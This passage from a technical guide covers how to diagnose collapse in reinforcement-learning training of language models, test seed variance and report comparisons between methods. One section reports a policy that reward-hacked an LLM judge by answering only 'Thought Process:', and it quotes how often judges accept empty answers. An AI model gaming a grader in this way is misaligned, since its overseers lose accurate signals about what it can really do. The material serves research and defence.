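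Some software faults produce no error message. Verma lists one in which new weights never reach the sampler, so the reward does not improve. In another, the trainer counts padding (the filler after an unfinished answer) as part of the answer, which distorts the loss. When format errors appear in evaluation but never in training, the two often use different prompt templates.

### The order of tests

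Tests that need new training should start from a checkpoint saved before the first warning sign and change one thing at a time. It also helps to resume once from that checkpoint with no changes, because if the failure does not recur, a stable run with a remedy is only weak evidence that the remedy worked.

The first test is to score the saved checkpoints on prompts the policy never saw, which requires no new training. If reward fell on these prompts but held steady on the training prompts, overfitting is the leading explanation. If reward fell on both, the policy got worse even on the prompts it trained on, so overfitting alone can't explain the failure.

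A faulty scorer gives misleading results on held-out prompts too, so the next step is to score answers by hand. If 5% of rewarded answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 rewarded answers has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong answer. A separate sample of unrewarded answers is also useful, because the scorer may reject a correct answer written as a fraction when the reference is a decimal.

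If the rewards are sound, the next test is to resume training with one update per batch. This removes stale rollouts, and clipping has no effect if the trainer computes both probabilities in the importance ratio. If the original run split each batch into parts, the test should use smaller batches so that each update still has the same number of rollouts. If training is stable, reusing rollouts was probably part of the cause. The tool-use runs by Liu and colleagues still failed in this test, which suggested a software problem.

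The fourth test swaps in a sampler that matches the trainer exactly. A team that samples with compressed weights can first try 16-bit weights, which is much easier than an exact match. In Verma's tests, a 4-bit sampler pushed 18.6% of token ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 and was about 5% slower. For a mixture-of-experts model, a separate run with replay can show whether expert choices are causing the problem.

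The learning rate is the last thing to test because lowering it slows almost every kind of failure, so a run that stays stable at a lower rate is weak evidence about the cause. At a tenth of the learning rate, the policy needs roughly ten times as many updates to move as far, so if the original run collapsed at step 300, the new run needs about 3,000 steps for a fair comparison. In *Beyond Precision*, the run with the lower rate improved suddenly around step 1,500, which suggests that it was not just a slower version of the run that collapsed.

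### A flawed reward that looked like instability

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judging whether each answer matched a reference answer. During training, answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL distance rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers as correct.

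The curves resemble a collapse caused by a bad update setting. The spread of rewards within groups would also shrink, because with four rollouts per prompt, a 90% acceptance rate leaves 66% of groups with identical rewards. But the settings were cautious, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a KL penalty and a single pass through a large prompt set. The optimiser had worked correctly on a faulty reward. Reading a few answers would have revealed the problem, but testing on held-out questions would not have if the same judge had scored them.

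Testing the judge before training takes even less effort. Zhao, Liu and colleagues submitted ten empty or generic answers, including a single colon, to questions from five benchmarks. On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 67% of them, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These models date from 2024, so current judges may do better, but even a fairly low rate of false acceptance can be dangerous on hard prompts. If a policy solves 5% of the problems and the judge accepts an empty answer 15% of the time, an empty answer gets three times the average reward of a real attempt.

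Removing the question from the 72B judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, cut its acceptance rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five votes made the judge worse on GSM8K, raising the rate to nearly 96%.

The most effective remedy was to train the judge on such answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B judge on 160,000 ordinary judgments and 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence, which they labelled as wrong. It accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers, but the test used fixed phrases, and a policy in training could still learn to exploit a different weakness.

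### A worked failure: training a programming agent

Verma also documents six attempts to train Qwen3-14B to repair software. The account comes from one practitioner working with one or a few GPUs, so it is more useful as an example of diagnosis than as evidence of how often each problem occurs.

The agent typed commands in a sealed environment to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in software projects. It earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The first attempt used plain GRPO on about 280 tasks, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Entropy fell first, from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. Rewards within groups became identical, the KL distance spiked, and answers shrank to about four tokens, but the software kept running without an error.

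| Attempt | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain GRPO | Entropy collapsed within 30 steps |
| 2 | Clip-Cov and a KL penalty of 0.001 | Entropy oscillated but no longer collapsed; rewards stayed sparse |
| 3 | Stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty, adjusted learning rate | Entropy was stable, but reward declined |
| 4 | New loss averaging, plus partial rewards | First stable reward, then overfitting on a small task set |
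| 5 | About 280 to 300 tasks, constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
| 6 | Lower, decaying learning rate; stronger Clip-Cov; KL penalty of 0.01 | Stable to step 146, but the agent did not learn |

Verma blames the first collapse on clipping limits that kept good but unlikely tokens from gaining probability. The second attempt is consistent with that explanation, but it added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty together, so it can't show that clipping was the cause. The learning rate was also ten times the one that worked for Cheng and colleagues, and no attempt changed only the learning rate. Taking one update per batch would have tested the clipping explanation more directly.

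The fifth attempt collapsed even though it used more tasks than the fourth, so more prompts don't guarantee stability. Verma attributes the collapse to the learning rate staying at its peak while entropy fell. The sixth attempt fixed the collapse with a decaying learning rate and several other changes.

By then the remaining problem was the training signal. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the partial rewards favoured activity such as running more commands, whether or not it fixed the bug. Verma also judged the tasks too hard for a 14B model and switched to distillation, in which the model writes answers and learns from the probabilities a stronger model assigns to them. Counting the groups of rollouts with differing test results before the first attempt would have revealed the shortage of successes much earlier.

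### Small stand-ins for large models

Repeating these tests on a very large model can be too expensive. In August 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues described stand-ins that keep only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Each token still passes through the same number of experts, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

To choose the experts, they run sample text through the full model and compare every pair of experts in each layer. The distance between experts $i$ and $j$ is

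$$D(i,j)=\alpha_r D_r(i,j)+\alpha_c D_c(i,j)+\alpha_f D_f(i,j).$$

$D_r$ measures the difference between their router weights, and $D_f$ the difference between the average inputs they receive. The coefficients $\alpha$ add up to 1. $D_c$ measures how rarely the same token uses both experts:

$$D_c(i,j)=1-\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens that use expert $i$ and $n_{ij}$ the number that use both. If two experts handle 100 tokens each and have 25 in common, $D_c$ is 0.75. A clustering algorithm groups nearby experts, and the stand-in keeps the most heavily used one from each group. It needs no retraining.

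| Model | Experts per layer | Chips | Time per step | Chip-hours per step | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 16 | 129 seconds | 0.573 | 93.5% |
| Its stand-in | 48 | 8 | 115 seconds | 0.255 | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 256 | 512 | 50 minutes | 426.7 | 95.0% |
| Its stand-in | 16 | 64 | 12 minutes | 12.8 | 58.5% |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then deliberately introduced two faults. The first reduced the precision of a scaling factor in the sampler's probability calculation. In both the full Qwen model and its 48-expert stand-in, the gap between sampler and trainer shifted and the KL distance rose. The second stopped the trainer from updating the policy, and reward stagnated in both models.

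These results support using stand-ins to investigate software faults, but neither test reproduced a collapse that develops over hundreds of steps, and neither fault was in the routing. The 33-fold reduction in chip-hours was for DeepSeek-V3.2, while the precision test used the Qwen stand-in, which reduced them by a little over half.

A stand-in's lower accuracy also changes how it trains. If every GSM8K problem had the average success rate, 58% of the full Qwen model's eight-rollout groups would produce no update, and under 1% of the 48-expert stand-in's. The figure would be 30% for a 64-expert stand-in, which scored 86%. So it is worth checking that a stand-in shows the same symptoms as the full model before testing repairs on it, and then confirming any successful repair on the full model.

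### Rolling back or restarting

Rolling back makes sense when an earlier checkpoint was healthy and the fix, such as a lower learning rate or a more precise sampler, can take effect partway through a run. Verma recommends stopping immediately if the loss contains invalid numbers or importance ratios explode, and stopping or rolling back if the KL distance spikes while the held-out score falls.

The checkpoint should come from before the first warning sign, which may be long before the reward falls. To prevent crashes from a full disk, Verma recommends copying checkpoints to separate storage and keeping only the latest two on the training machine. With a save every 20 steps, the latest two go back at most 40 steps, so a failure that takes 200 steps to develop requires the older copies.

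The optimiser's state should be restored along with the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Each new squared gradient typically has a weight of 0.1% in that average, so one gradient 850 times the usual size makes later steps about 27 times smaller, unless gradient clipping shrinks that gradient first. The effect takes thousands of steps to fade, and during that time the policy can look stable only because it is barely moving.

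Restarting from the original model is safer if the fault was there from the first step. A policy trained on a flawed reward may have learned to exploit it, and a run with the wrong prompt template has no checkpoint from before the error. Restarting is also better if the answers from every available checkpoint already vary too little for learning to continue. In a comparison between methods, a run that needed a repair should restart with it in place, because otherwise the final score depends partly on when someone intervened.

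## Repeating runs and comparing methods

One good run shows that a method can work, but is little evidence of how often it will. Comparing two methods therefore requires knowing how much scores vary between runs of the same method, because a gain smaller than that variation could easily be luck.

Researchers ran into this problem before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant. If the groups had been labeled as two different algorithms, one would have looked like a real improvement over the other.

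### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What differs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Starting values of any new weights, such as a LoRA adapter | Change only this seed |
| Data order | Which prompts share a batch, and when | Reshuffle the prompts and keep the other seeds |
| Rollout sampling | Which answers the policy happens to write | Change only the sampling seed |
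| Hardware nondeterminism | Rounding, through the order of additions | Repeat the run with every seed fixed |
| Final test | Which answers the finished model happens to write | Test one checkpoint several times |

Papers often use "seed" to mean the first three sources together. In full fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed mainly affects the rollouts and the order of the prompts.

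The sources inside training also affect one another. A rounding difference can change one sampled token, which changes the rest of the rollout, the next update and all later rollouts. This is why the collapsed Gemma run did not collapse again when it was repeated with the same seeds. Batch-invariant kernels can help make a run repeatable, but an exact repeat doesn't show how other seeds would do.

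Test noise is easier to separate because it enters after training has finished. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread due to training, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ the noise in one pass through the test, and $K$ the number of passes averaged for each run, the measured spread satisfies

$$\sigma_{\text{measured}}^2=\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{K}.$$

### Test noise that looks like training noise

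*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured test noise by evaluating nine finished models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each, without further training. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds. The variation was largest on two small competition benchmarks, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. On AIME, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

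The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the largest cannot come from independent sampling alone. A score on 30 independently sampled answers has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or 9.1 points. The higher figures are more plausibly the range between the best and worst seeds. Even so, noise this large can hide the gains that many papers report or be mistaken for them. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several 1.5B models given extra reinforcement learning, the models' AIME 2024 scores fell entirely within the range of the starting model's scores.

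If the spread from training is 1 point and the noise from one pass through the test is 8 points, the measured spread with one pass per run is 8.1 points, almost all of it test noise. Averaging ten passes per run, the minimum Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces the measured spread to 2.7 points, and averaging 64 reduces it to 1.4. Extra passes take far less compute than extra training runs, so it makes sense to add them until test noise is small compared with the spread from training.

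The same formula can recover the spread from training. If repeated tests of one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 2 points, and single tests of different runs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, then training contributes a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.5^2-2^2}=1.5$ points.

Extra passes over a test set don't make up for having too few questions. Verma describes a ranking of models that was based on 36 test questions and changed when the test grew to 500. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500.

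Test settings can also create false differences between methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model's AIME 2024 scores also differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, though chance could explain much of that difference. If each score averaged ten passes, and single passes had a standard deviation of 8 points, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by about 6 points.

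### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $\sigma$ be the run-to-run spread and $\delta$ the smallest gain worth detecting. With $n$ runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. To detect the gain reliably, $\delta$ must equal $z_\alpha+z_\beta$ standard errors, which gives

$$n=\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The value of $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance. The value of $z_\beta$ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gain of size $\delta$, and is 0.84 for 80% power. Together they give $2(1.96+0.84)^2\approx15.7$.

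With a spread $\sigma$ of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The number of runs grows with the square of the spread and shrinks with the square of the gain, so halving the spread cuts the runs needed to a quarter. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that $\sigma$ is known. When it gives only a few runs, adding one or two allows for estimating $\sigma$ from the same runs.

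Many papers use three or fewer runs per method. If scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, comparing three runs per method would detect a true 5-point gain only about 16% of the time. If the measured standard deviation was also 5 points, the averages would have to differ by more than 11 points to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the true gain. Significant results from small comparisons therefore tend to exaggerate the improvement.

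In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to reason in Greek. When accuracy failed to improve, they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. They checked the variation between runs only after this, by training one configuration three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40, both more than they could do.

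Choosing a measure that varies less between runs can help more than adding runs. In all three of those runs, the models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, although their accuracy differed. Three runs were therefore enough to see that training had changed the language of the reasoning, which was the project's main purpose.

### Measured spreads

Published differences between repeated runs are often much smaller than 5 points. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports three GRPO runs training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. Their average scores on six benchmarks were 50.22%, 50.16% and 49.50%, a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

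*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3B models that look up information before answering. Across five seeds, the average score on seven benchmarks had a spread of 0.8 points. On individual benchmarks, the spread ranged from 0.7 points on TriviaQA, which has 11,313 test questions, to 2.6 points on Bamboogle, which has 125, so that 2.6 points is only about three questions.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) compares three nearly identical runs of an 8B programming agent from the OpenThoughts-Agent project. The checkpoints came from different training steps, and one run also used a different learning rate. The spread in scores was 0.8 points on the main benchmarks and 1.0 on the others. Testing one checkpoint twice gave scores that differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most individual benchmarks, so test noise probably accounts for much of the variation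 between runs on any one of them.

The last column of the table applies the formula to a 1-point gain, at 5% significance and 80% power.

| Study | Task | Runs | Spread | Runs per method for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Mathematics, GRPO | 3 | 0.4 points | 3 |
| Ma and colleagues | Search agent | 5 | 0.8 points | 11 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Programming agent, other benchmarks | 3 | 1.0 point | 16 |
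| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning, supervised | 3 | 4.4 points | 304 |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. The mathematics score averages over 16 answers per problem and across six benchmarks, which removes much of the test noise. On AIME 2024 alone, the same three GRPO runs had a spread of 1.2 points.

The runs also cover different parts of training. All three programming agents started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and were compared only during the stable period before a later collapse, so their spread excludes the collapse and any variation from the supervised stage. Scores in the programming study also varied less at 32B than at 7B. A spread is therefore useful for planning another experiment only if the model, task, test and length of training are similar.

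A spread estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For the GRPO runs, this interval is 0.2 to 2.5 points, so the number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gain could be from 1 to about 100. With five runs, the upper limit falls to 2.9 times the measured spread, and with ten runs it falls to 1.8 times.

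If several methods vary by similar amounts between runs, combining their spreads gives a better estimate of that variation. Shan and colleagues also ran VC-PPO, which uses a value network, three times and got an average of 50.85% with a spread of 0.4 points. They ran their own method, GenAC, once and got 51.90%. If GenAC varies as much as GRPO and VC-PPO, its 1.9-point lead over GRPO is significant at the 5% level, but its 1.05-point lead over VC-PPO is not. The paper describes GenAC as clearly better than both, but more GenAC runs would be needed to support the claim about VC-PPO.

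Rankings of training data call for similar caution. Raoof and colleagues trained one agent on each of eight data sources, and the average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a gap below about 2.8 points could easily be chance. The best source led the next by 4.3 points, which is probably a real difference. The order of the six lowest sources means little because their scores were within 2.1 points of one another.

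### When the seed decides whether a run collapses

A standard deviation describes scores that cluster around an average, and is much less informative when some runs succeed and others collapse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, the two Qwen3-1.7B runs that rewarded brevity only in correct answers had similar accuracy at first. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens per answer.

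| Step | Run that held | Run that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 tokens | 87.8%, 4,753 tokens |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 tokens | 67.8%, 970 tokens |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 tokens | 55.8%, 984 tokens |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |

The two runs average 72.0% at step 1,200, but each is more than 12 points from that average. Someone who stopped both runs at step 400 would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. The answers in one run were already 41% shorter by then, but this was not an obvious warning because the reward was designed to shorten them.

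Methods with the same average score can also differ in risk. Suppose method A scores 70% in each of ten runs, while method B scores 75% in nine and 25% in the tenth. Both average 70%. A team that can discard a failed run would prefer B, while a team with the budget for only one large run might choose A. Reporting the collapse rate and the average score of the runs that did not collapse would help each team choose.

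Some robust statistics hide collapses even more completely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends comparing game-playing agents using confidence intervals, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. This average keeps a few unusual scores from dominating a comparison. But if one run in ten collapses, it discards that run along with the other low scores, so readers also need the collapse rate.

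Measuring how often training collapses takes many runs. If one of two runs collapses, the true collapse rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. If none of three runs collapses, the rate could still be as high as 63%, and if none of ten collapses, it could be as high as 26%. Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 10% rate takes about 17 runs per method at 80% power.

Each run in the length-penalty study took about 48 GPU-hours, so comparing two methods with 17 runs each would have taken about 1,600 GPU-hours, three times the total for the study's reported configurations. The paper acknowledges that it could not measure the collapse rate. It proposes an adaptive reward called ACOER, which stayed stable in the reported run. This is weak evidence that ACOER is safer than the simpler reward, which would also have a 50% chance of staying stable in a single run if it collapsed half the time. Five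 stable runs in a row would be much better evidence, because a method with a 50% collapse rate would have only a 3% chance of producing them.

The Greek runs may have had a milder version of this problem. Two scored about 76%, while the run that scored 68.7% left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. If so, a sample-size calculation based on one standard deviation gives only a rough estimate, and researchers should report the rate of format failures alongside accuracy.

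### Pairing runs by seed

Giving both methods the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. Each pair shares the starting weights, the order of the prompts and, where possible, the rollouts, and the analysis uses the difference in score within each pair. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, the number of pairs needed is

$$n=\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}.$$

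If scores have a spread of 5 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 pairs when the paired scores are uncorrelated, 22 when their correlation is 0.5, and 9 when it is 0.8.

The correlation between paired runs may be low in ordinary reinforcement learning. Once the methods make different updates, their policies produce different answers even with the same sampling seed, and the runs drift apart. Pairing is still worth doing because it takes no extra training, but the correlation has to be estimated from the completed runs. Assuming a high value in advance could leave the experiment with far too few runs.

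Pairing the test questions is more dependable. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and on 50 of them only one model is right. If one model is right on 30 of those and the other on 20, their accuracy differs by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of about 2.9 at 70% accuracy. Pairing makes the comparison between two particular checkpoints more precise, but it doesn't show whether new training runs would give the same result.

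In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model sometimes improves when a coin toss decides which answers earn a reward. They compared two checkpoints of the 7B model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more specialised text. To keep each of the 16 pairs of runs matched throughout training, they started both checkpoints from identical LoRA weights and trained them on the same saved answers with the same random rewards.

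When both checkpoints were trained on the same answers, written by the later checkpoint, accuracy on simple arithmetic problems rose by an average of 13.7 points for the later checkpoint and 2.9 for the earlier one. Differences in the sampled answers or their rewards therefore could not explain the gap. Individual runs still varied widely. When trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

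### Why the best seed is a poor summary

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the later checkpoint in the usual way, with fresh rollouts and random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy. Researchers who ran the experiment only once could have found a large improvement or none.

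They also report many results as the highest score across seeds, using four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones. More seeds make a lucky run more likely. If 20% of runs succeed, the chance of at least one success is 59% with four seeds and 83% with eight. Comparing maxima is fair only when both methods have the same number of runs, and even then it gives little information about a typical result.

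The paper's largest experiment used 32 seeds for each of two kinds of prompt. Both contained random tokens in place of a question, but one also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best run with the instruction rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while no recorded score without it exceeded 23%. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because both conditions had the same large number of seeds.

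Random rewards are also a useful control when testing a real reward. If a model improves about as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the improvement doesn't show that it learned from the correct rewards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this control in a later stage of reinforcement learning. Training with correct rewards cut the share of responses without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards made almost no difference.

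### Choosing checkpoints without the test set

Reporting a method's best test score across checkpoints exaggerates its performance in a similar way. Suppose a policy's true accuracy stays constant over ten checkpoints, and each test score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be 7.7 points too high on average. A method tested at more checkpoints gets a larger advantage, even if it is no better.

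Researchers should choose the checkpoint using a separate validation set, or fix the number of training steps in advance. They should then use the test set only to evaluate that checkpoint. If several checkpoints have similar validation scores, a simple rule such as taking the latest one avoids a second round of selection.

The same applies to choosing settings. Ma and colleagues chose the settings specific to SD-Search using validation questions from two datasets, then kept them unchanged on all seven benchmarks. Raoof and colleagues developed their data recipe on three benchmarks and kept five others aside until the work was finished. Testing on held-back benchmarks can reveal whether developers have gradually fitted their recipe to a familiar one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which is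 consistent with recipes having been fitted to AIME 2024.

Peak scores can still be informative if they appear beside final ones. For methods that collapsed, the length-penalty study reports scores at both their peak and step 1,200, which shows how much they improved and that the gain did not last. But it reports its accuracy-only GRPO baseline at step 1,000, its peak in the evaluation period, so that baseline isn't directly comparable with methods reported at the final step.

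### A reporting checklist

- **Every run:** the number planned in advance and the score of each one, including runs that crashed, collapsed or restarted.
- **What varied:** whether the runs differed in starting weights, prompt order, rollout sampling, hardware or settings.
- **Collapse:** the definition, the number of runs that met it, and the step at which each one did.
- **Training spread:** the standard deviation and a confidence interval, with the average of surviving runs shown separately if any collapsed.
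- **Test noise:** the number of questions, the passes through the test, and the spread from testing one checkpoint repeatedly.
- **Test settings:** temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt template, answer checker, and versions of the hardware and software.
- **Checkpoint choice:** the rule, the data it used, and the full curve of every run.
- **Baselines:** the same number of runs and the same tuning effort as the new method, with a label on any score copied from another paper.
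- **Paired results:** the difference within each pair as well as the two averages.
- **Single runs:** a clear label when repeating the run was too expensive, with the spread from smaller runs of the same recipe if they exist.
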